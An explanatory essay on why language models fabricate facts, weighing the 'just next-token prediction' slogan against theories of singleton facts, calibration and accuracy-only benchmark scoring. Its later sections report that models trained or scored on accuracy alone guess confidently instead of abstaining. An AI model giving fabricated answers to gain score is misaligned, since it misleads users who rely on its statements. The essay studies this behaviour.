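# How Well "It's Just Next-Token Prediction" Explains the Failures of Language Models

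## What the claim says and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a simple procedure uses those probabilities to write the continuation one word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but they sometimes make up a court case, a journal article or a date that is specific and plausible but false, and for which the model has no basis. Such a statement is a fabrication, more commonly called a "hallucination".

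People often explain fabrications by saying that the model "just predicts the likeliest next token", a token being a word or a piece of a word. The slogan has many variants, such as "spicy autocomplete", and appears in respected magazines as well as in online arguments. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that chatbots write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes the line to attack it in her 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, which also happens to show the explanation at its most convincing.

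Piper ran GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as it came out of the first stage of training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with a clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire". No American president resigned before 1974, and Rutherford B. Hayes, the president in 1880, served out his term. Piper's explanation is essentially the one in the slogan. In the text GPT-2 learned from, words like these are probably followed by more about the person, so the program produced more, in the vocabulary of a political history textbook, and made all of it up. That seems right for this case, but it is much less clear that the same explanation applies when a current chatbot gets one date wrong after getting fifty right.

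### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "un", "believ" and "able" as an example of one word split into three tokens. Developers build the vocabulary of tokens from a body of text before training and then keep it fixed. A fixed program called the tokenizer converts text to tokens and back. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). Given "The capital of Germany is", a model with a vocabulary of that size returns around 100,000 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. The probabilities add up to one, and a good model assigns most of the probability to "Berlin".

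Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability to any text, however long. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor is one next-token prediction. The equation holds for every distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any of them, including the one that describes how a careful expert writes.

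For example, given the prompt "The US president in 1880 was", a model might predict the next word with probabilities of 0.5 for "Rutherford", 0.3 for "James" and 0.2 for "Chester". These numbers are invented, and the example treats whole words as tokens. The table shows two possible answers from start to end.

| Answer | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
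| Rutherford B. Hayes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.441 |
| James A. Garfield | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.228 |

Garfield won the 1880 election but took office in March 1881, so the lower row is a mistake that a person might also make.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program runs through a huge body of text and, at each position, computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If a training document ends in "Rutherford B. Hayes", the three penalties are −ln 0.5 = 0.69, −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.98 = 0.02, or about 0.27 per token. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The calculation doesn't take into account whether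 the text is true, so a web page that wrongly names Garfield pulls the weights towards Garfield. But if most pages name Hayes, the pull towards the right answer is stronger.

Pretraining produces a base model, such as the GPT-2 that Piper used. Given a question, a base model is as likely to continue it as to answer it. Companies turn the base model into an assistant by post-training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the two usual methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces responses and receives a reward that reflects what human raters prefer. Both methods change the weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training alters the predictor itself rather than just filtering its output.

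A decoding rule then picks the actual tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which in the example gives Hayes every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and would produce "James A. Garfield" in about 23 answers out of 100. Most systems also have a temperature setting. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so T = 0.5 turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 and makes the wrong first name rarer. None of this helps if the model gives the wrong name the higher probability. If "James" were at 0.5 and "Rutherford" at 0.3, greedy decoding would start on the wrong president every time.

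The word "model" is ambiguous here. Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that, strictly speaking, the model is only the function from a string of tokens to a set of probabilities, which does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A basic chatbot adds one loop that samples tokens and another that alternates between the user's turns and the system's. Commercial products add search, tools and much else.

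### Four readings of the slogan

With these parts in view, "it just predicts the likeliest next token" can mean at least four things:

- The output reading: the model produces text one token at a time.
- The training reading: its developers trained it to predict text.
- The likeliest-token reading: it always emits the token with the highest probability.
- The nothing-else reading: nothing goes on inside it except a tally of which tokens tend to follow which.

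The output reading is true of the models behind today's main chatbots, which are built to generate text one token at a time. But it tells us surprisingly little about them. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that generating a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document at once. This follows from the chain rule of probability. Writing one token at a time therefore cannot be the whole reason a model fabricates, since sampling complete answers from the same distribution would produce the same fabrications.

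The training reading is true of pretraining but false if it means that the model has had no other training. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) note that most contemporary models also go through reinforcement learning, some of it on human feedback and some on rule-based rewards, though they grant that pretraining still uses the vast majority of data and computing power. Post-training also makes the meaning of "predict" less clear. In a base model, a probability of 0.5 for "Rutherford" is an estimate of how often that name would come next in text of this kind. After training on rewards, the number is closer to a tendency to write "Rutherford", and there is no longer a body of text that it forecasts.

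Greedy decoding, one of several rules for choosing tokens, picks the most likely token at each step, and an operator can switch it on or off. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024), a paper on finding security flaws in code, wrongly presents this setting as the general rule when it says that a model "generates the most likely next token" at each step. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely text. Suppose one first token has probability 0.4 and two equally likely continuations, while another has probability 0.35 and only one possible continuation. Greedy decoding picks the token at 0.4 and produces a text with probability 0.2, missing the text with probability 0.35.

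The nothing-else reading is an empirical claim about what training has built, so testing it requires looking inside the model. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes early evidence from a model that learned to predict the next character of product reviews. The model came to track whether a review was angry or happy, because knowing the mood made the next character easier to predict. A later case is more striking because the task was itself next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Scott Alexander cites the finding in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* to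 argue that people who use the slogan confuse what a training process rewards with what the trained system does. Some evidence also suggests that models prepare later words before they write earlier ones.

Hussain and colleagues joke that, by the slogan's logic, evolution made human beings "just next-child producers". Their point is that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. This does not show that a language model is sophisticated, and in any particular case a tally of frequent phrases may explain most of its output.

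### What an explanation of failure has to do

The same process produces both "Hayes" and "Garfield". The model computes probabilities and the decoding rule picks tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong. A warehouse fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one warehouse burned and the one next door didn't, because both had it. The output reading has the same weakness as an explanation of error.

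Philosophers have made this complaint in the related debate about whether language models have minds. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that one can describe any output as next-token prediction once it has appeared, but that this description does not help predict what a model will and will not do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experimental study of model behaviour, responds to the claim in much the same way, saying that token prediction explains a mechanism but not the particular finding.

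*ChatGPT is Bullshit*, one of the harshest critiques of chatbots, argues that these systems aim to produce convincing text and have no concern for truth. Yet in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), it allows that being true is one way of being a likely continuation. If people write true sentences more often than chance would have it, true sentences will on the whole be likelier than false ones. Likelihood and truth would then mostly coincide, and the interesting cases are those where they differ.

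So an explanation of a failure should identify something that is present when the model goes wrong and absent when it goes right. It should also let us predict which questions the model will get wrong and say what change would make the errors rarer. An explanation that fits right and wrong answers equally well does none of these things.

Bachmann and Nagarajan give an explanation that starts from next-token prediction and meets this standard. In their task, the prompt describes a map in which several paths lead out from a central point, and it names a destination at the end of one of them. The model must write out the path from the centre to the destination, which is easy to find by working backwards from the destination. During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier steps whenever it predicts the next one (the standard method, called teacher forcing). From the second step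 onwards, it can therefore succeed by finding the single link that leads on from the current point, without using the destination. Only the first step requires foresight, and once the model has learned this shortcut, the later steps no longer provide the training signal that would have taught it that foresight.

Two quite different model designs, the Transformer and Mamba, failed on this puzzle, even on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. Training the models to predict several tokens ahead, without showing them the partial answer, fixed the failure in some settings. Here the explanation lets us predict which token will be wrong, understand why the others will be right, and see what to change. It concerns small models on an artificial task, so it doesn't explain why language models invent court cases. But it shows that the training reading can explain a failure once someone adds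 the details. A statistical theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text similarly helps explain fabrication.

A better-known argument only partly meets the standard. If each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, and the model never recovers from an error, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability of about (1 − ε)^L. With ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error exceeds 0.86. The argument therefore predicts that long answers go wrong more often. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that it assumes an error rate without explaining where errors come from, and that it might not apply to a system that checks its work and backtracks. The formula also assumes that only one wording is acceptable, but most facts can be worded in many ways. It does little to explain a false date, which is only a few tokens long.

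### The parrot and the slogan's defenders

Much of the slogan's authority comes from the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used in a paper with a wider purpose. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asks whether language models are getting too big. It discusses the energy and money used in training and the undocumented biases in web text. It also warns that research effort is going into benchmark scores instead of language understanding, and that readers can be harmed when they take synthetic text for a person's considered statement. The parrot comparison comes late in the paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that human conversation depends on people who have intentions and model each other's minds, whereas a language model learns only from the forms of language. They conclude that it stitches those forms together "according to probabilistic information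 about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning".

This is a claim about meaning and intent, not a theory of when models err, and it would apply equally to a model that never got a fact wrong. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes Bender saying the parrot image was meant "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". The systems that the 2021 paper lists, from BERT to GPT-3 and Switch-C, also predate chatbots with heavy post-training. Lin, who includes the parrot in a survey of misconceptions about language models, says such phrases mislead mainly after people detach them from their original arguments. The paper's practical concern still holds, because fluent text invites trust even though nobody vouches for it, and this is how an invented citation misleads a reader.

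The slogan also has able defenders. One reader of The Argument replied to Piper that a language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage of its production. On this view, post-training and the hidden instructions that companies add only change the probabilities, and nearly everything the system knows was already in the base model. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) extends the defence to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Using GPT-5 as its example, it argues that the model's reasoning is an advanced feature that runs on token completion and does not make the system a different kind of thing.

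These are correct as defences of the output reading, and Piper's flat denial that chatbots are "simply next-token predictors" does not refute them. But the nothing-else reading does not follow from the output reading. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, calls this mistaken inference the Redescription Fallacy. Describing a piano as a set of hammers that strike strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony. To rule out a capacity, the critic needs evidence that a system of this kind could not have it. Rejecting the inference still leaves open whether a given model reasons or knows when it lacks an answer.

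### Where to stop describing

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that "just a next-token predictor" stops at an arbitrary level of description. They imagine two models, one good at baseball questions and the other at baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but does badly when asked how to whisk an egg. The example is effective against the bare slogan, but a defender can easily reply that the first model learned from text about baseball. This reply still reads the claim as one about training, and only adds the data, which the slogan leaves out.

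They next argue that what a thing is depends on what people have optimised it for. Someone who insists that a model only predicts tokens could go further and call it a number cruncher, since at bottom it only does arithmetic. In their view, the reason to call it a token predictor instead is that developers tuned the arithmetic to predict tokens. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it is now a toy because its makers reworked it as one. WD-40 is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody has reformulated it for that job. By this standard an assistant is like Play-Doh. Its developers have retrained it to answer questions and give advice, so it has become more than a token predictor.

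This is a fair reply to the word "just", but it has two limits. It doesn't apply to base models, since nobody has retuned them for anything else. It also concerns only what a system is for, which doesn't explain the system's errors. Knowing that a thermometer is for measuring temperature, for example, doesn't explain why a particular one reads two degrees high.

The last argument compares the slogan with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. On this account, most biologists now find that view too narrow, because genes work only as parts of organised genomes and organisms. The argument is that a model likewise assembles a paragraph by picking tokens, but has also learned a network of relations among tokens that makes the paragraph coherent. The support offered for the comparison is a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning,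 in which a learner tries responses at random and repeats the ones that succeed. The similarity fits post-training better than pretraining, where the program shows the model the right token at every step, so there is no trial and error.

Shanahan, whom they cite as a leading advocate of the reductive view, disowns it. He writes that, with hindsight, he should have said many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. They can no longer name him as an opponent, but their argument is no weaker. Their alternative has a more serious problem. They conclude that language models are both next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices". That is probably true, but it is true of every answer a model gives, so it explains no better than the slogan why GPT-2's answer about a president who resigned under fire was false.

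## An unknown birthday, and what training and scoring explain

Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a birthday in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, none of which is in autumn. In the revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

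The slogan explains why models answer a question about a birthday with a date, since a date usually follows such a question. It doesn't explain why these dates are wrong when models rarely get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leaves a base model with errors on some kinds of facts and not on others. They then argue that the usual way of scoring models gives developers little reason to remove those errors.

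### Writing an answer and checking one

The proof compares writing statements with checking them. Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. In the checking task, half of the test items are valid statements, in the same proportions as in the text that the training data comes from. The other half are errors, all equally likely. A language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise.

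Theorem 1 links the error rates of the two tasks, assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that a statement sampled from the model is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items the model mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

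Suppose the training data never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model labels them all errors. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Nothing is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

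The factor of two comes from splitting the statements at the cut-off. Each false statement above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the cut-off, the labelling mistakes are true statements to which the model gave too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the statements below the cut-off the right total probability. Each true statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

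The theorem is consistent with the existence of models that never state a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check several in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything is so badly calibrated that δ is close to 1, and the bound becomes trivial. A perfect copy of the distribution behind the text is calibrated and makes no errors, which the theorem allows because the copy also labels nearly every test item correctly, but no finite amount of data would produce such a copy. A program that recites random training documents also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to truths outside those documents, so it is miscalibrated unless the documents cover everything.

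Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the statements above the cut-off make up 40% of real text but the model gives them only 30% of its probability, scaling them up and the others down would lower the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. This fits OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which they reprint in the 2025 version. The base model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

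### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data. On such facts, a model's fabrication rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. The 2024 setting had no prompts and no option to abstain, and Theorem 3 of the *Nature* paper adds both.

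In that theorem, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know." A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the N training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

The proportion of facts that appear only once in the training data, called the singleton rate, estimates how often a question will concern a fact that is missing from the data. Similarly, if a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings and 200 are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

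The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that no training method can do well on questions whose answers are missing from the training data. The trained model cannot depend on an answer that was never in its data. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, and no model of any size or design could guess it better than chance.

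The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, perfect calibration and N = 100 million. The second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so the model is wrong at least 18% of the time. With N = 1 million, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the bound falls to about 8%. With N = 100,000 it falls below zero and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues' plain-language version, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% fabrications, leaves out these corrections.

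By the same theorem, an efficient, calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most about 20.1% in the first of these cases, so the lower bound is nearly tight. The method memorises every answer in the training data. On any other question, it abstains exactly as often as the writers of that data do, and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns how often writers abstain on a question, which need not match whether the model itself knows the answer.

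Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound sets no meaningful minimum on errors. Models do rarely get them wrong. Birthdays that appear only in an obituary are the opposite case. Unlike the slogan alone, this explanation distinguishes Einstein's birthday from Kalai's and lets us predict which kind of question models will get wrong.

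The singleton theorem explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so a real article tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues accept that this should mean a low singleton rate, yet language models are notorious for fabricating references. They point out that a lower bound allows for more errors than it predicts, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but it is a second explanation, which the theorem does not quantify.

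A rival theory might cover this case. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat recall of random facts as a test of whether a claim is on a list, when there is too little memory to store the list exactly. They prove that the most efficient use of the memory is to give high confidence to some claims that aren't on the list, rather than to abstain or forget some entries. This holds even with perfect data and optimal training. On this account, errors depend on how much a model has to store as well as on how often each fact appeared, so a model could still get a fact wrong even if it appeared five times.

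### Where next-word prediction comes in

These proofs use only the probability of a whole answer, so they don't depend on the model writing one token at a time. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues state that the analysis doesn't rely on properties of next-word prediction or of the Transformer, and they remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their view, the errors arise from fitting the model to the distribution of language.

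The theorems in the *Nature* version are essentially the same as in 2025, but the wording is much closer to the slogan. The abstract attributes hallucination to "next-word prediction", and a section heading attributes it to "next-word pretraining". A reader could easily mistake the theorems for a proof of the popular explanation.

A more detailed version of the training explanation still holds. A base model fabricates because training fits it to a finite sample with a loss that rewards calibration, and because some facts in that sample follow no pattern and are rarely repeated. "It was trained to predict text" covers the first cause but omits the second, which explains why the model is more likely to fabricate a person's birthday than a country's capital.

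The nothing-else reading does describe one type of model in the paper. A trigram model, a standard design in the 1980s and 1990s, picks each word from a tally of what followed the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must make the same prediction for both. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will be wrong at least half the time if the two prompts are equally common. Current models hardly ever make this mistake. Their failures at counting letters may also come from a poor representation of the input, but a trigram model would fail far more widely than they do.

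The bound also applies only to base models. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues described a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, abstains on everything else, and never fabricates. Theorem 1 implies that this program is miscalibrated, which they regard as a good thing in an assistant. An assistant that abstains whenever it is unsure is miscalibrated in the narrow sense that its output no longer matches the distribution of its training text, even if every confidence figure it reports is accurate.

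OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that fabrications are inevitable. It adds that even a small model can abstain. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. So Theorem 3 alone cannot explain why a chatbot still invents a birthday after post-training.

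### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varying the singleton rate directly. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using counts of what followed the previous item in the training data. Each training example was a film fact in six parts, such as actor, director and year. They drew 10,000 examples at a time from distributions that repeated facts to different degrees. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

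The slope is about half what one fabrication per singleton would give. The theorem allows this because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. The singleton rate is therefore only a rough guide to the number of errors. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

They next fine-tuned four small Transformers, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer fabrications. They also tested the calibration term by deliberately making a model overconfident. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training the smallest T5 model. Miscalibration rose and the fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving under ordinary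 training. The effect depended on timing in the GPT-2 models, which improved by only 8 to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training and got worse when it came at the end.

Every model in these experiments trained on next-token prediction, so the differences in error rate came from the data and how often it was repeated. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the facts are artificial. The test also wasn't fully independent. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

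Real facts may not be as arbitrary as the theorem requires. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of the 2024 result: each document contains one statement, all the training statements are true, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, a model could almost never state a new truth. In science, some unseen claims are much more plausible than others, so the paper replaces the last assumption with a "frontier" of reasonable conjectures.

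They asked models for chemical formulas with given properties and for changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given regulatory activity. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge ended. In two families of models, training sets with more singletons led to a larger number of exact discoveries. So a model that gives probability to statements it hasn't seen can produce new truths as well as errors. If conjectures on the frontier are true half the time, each discovery comes with one fabrication on average. Training a model never to go beyond its data would prevent the discoveries along with the fabrications.

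*Innovation* (2026) identifies another limit of the earlier theorem, which is that one form of the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The paper also discusses a weaker version of the equal-likelihood assumption, in which an unseen statement's chance of being true may differ from the average by a fixed factor. The core result is therefore more robust than the original assumptions suggest, but nobody has measured the singleton rate, calibration and fabrication rate together in a frontier model.

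### Why guessing scores well

The second half of the explanation is about what happens after pretraining. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Most benchmarks report accuracy, with one point for a right answer and none for anything else.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right. If it answers, it earns 0.4 points on average, and if it abstains it earns nothing. Accuracy therefore favours answering, and it would still do so at 1 in 365. Now subtract a point for each error. The answer earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, and abstaining is better. With a penalty of L for an error, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only if

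p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 thus sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The rule is old, and some school examinations have used it.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in popular rankings and model announcements. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains fabrications could score 5 or 6.

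Accuracy measures only the share of questions a model gets right, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, with average scores of −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. OpenAI reports somewhat different figures from its own earlier run, but the pattern is the same.

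Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with a note on every question saying that only correct answers would count, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now abstained on just 1.5% of questions. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% wrong. Its abstention rate had fallen by roughly 62 points, and its accuracy had risen by about 6 points. So only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it had given before. In the first test, it had mostly abstained on questions that it would have got wrong.

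GPT-5-mini thus made errors on 21% of questions under one instruction and 77% under another, with the same weights and the same token-by-token process. Someone who knew only that the model predicts tokens could not have known which error rate to expect, but the scoring account predicts the direction of the change.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". No single penalty for errors suits every use, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong elevator load limit. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

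Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing fabrications. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers applied the method to four frontier models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the method and then with it.

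| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Penalty of 1, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

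As the first column shows, the method lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would reject it. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers, from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. This share is the first column minus the second.

With the rule stated, the method improves every score, but two details weaken the case for open rubrics in particular. When the stated penalty was zero, the method couldn't abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore come from a different procedure. The second column also shows that a penalty favours the method even when the model doesn't see the rule. Most of the method's advantage comes from penalising errors, though stating the penalty also lets a model adapt to it. GPT-5's score, for instance,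 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 just from seeing the rule.

However, the models adapted too little and still answered too often for the confidence that the rule required. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The models were given the threshold, so a hidden scoring rule can't explain their remaining errors.

### Rewarding abstention during training

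A benchmark score affects a model only through its developers' choices. A reward in reinforcement learning changes the weights directly, so training experiments offer a cleaner test of the incentive. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on factual questions from NaturalQuestions with different rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

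| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

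The binary reward eliminated abstention in both models, as the scoring argument predicts. Qwen's errors rose from 44.5% to 63.0% because it had often abstained before, while Llama's fell because it had seldom abstained and training made more of its answers right. A reward for accuracy therefore encourages guessing, but it need not increase fabrication overall. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) finds that systems that search for information before answering also get no signal from a binary reward about when to give up.

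Models rewarded for abstaining can learn to abstain on nearly everything. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a small IBM model, Granite, on multiple-choice medical questions, with −1 for an error and various rewards for "I don't know". Granite abstained on 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a larger Qwen model abstained on only 41%. Its errors fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% for the untrained model without the option to abstain, but its accuracy also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

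*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this collapse happens. Training adjusts shared weights in small steps, so if answering everything loses points on average, each step makes the model less likely to answer, even on questions that it would get right. A rational agent following the formula above would abstain only on questions below the threshold. The size of each step depends on how often the model still answers, so once it has almost stopped, the reward can't reverse the change. Training usually also pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. In the paper's live tests, models stopped answering questions that they could still solve, and did so within ten training steps.

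Their remedy has the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, with a reward for accurate reports. The system abstains only at deployment, by withholding answers below a chosen confidence. KARL instead samples several answers to each question during training. It penalizes abstention if at least one of them is right and rewards it if none is. In *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the reward for abstaining also depends on the model's other attempts at the question. This method beat a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets and preserved baseline accuracy.

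These experiments are good evidence that rewards affect fabrication. They also show that fixing the problem takes more than subtracting a point for each error. Even with KARL, which struck a better balance, Llama gave fewer right answers than with the binary reward (42.7% against 56.3%).

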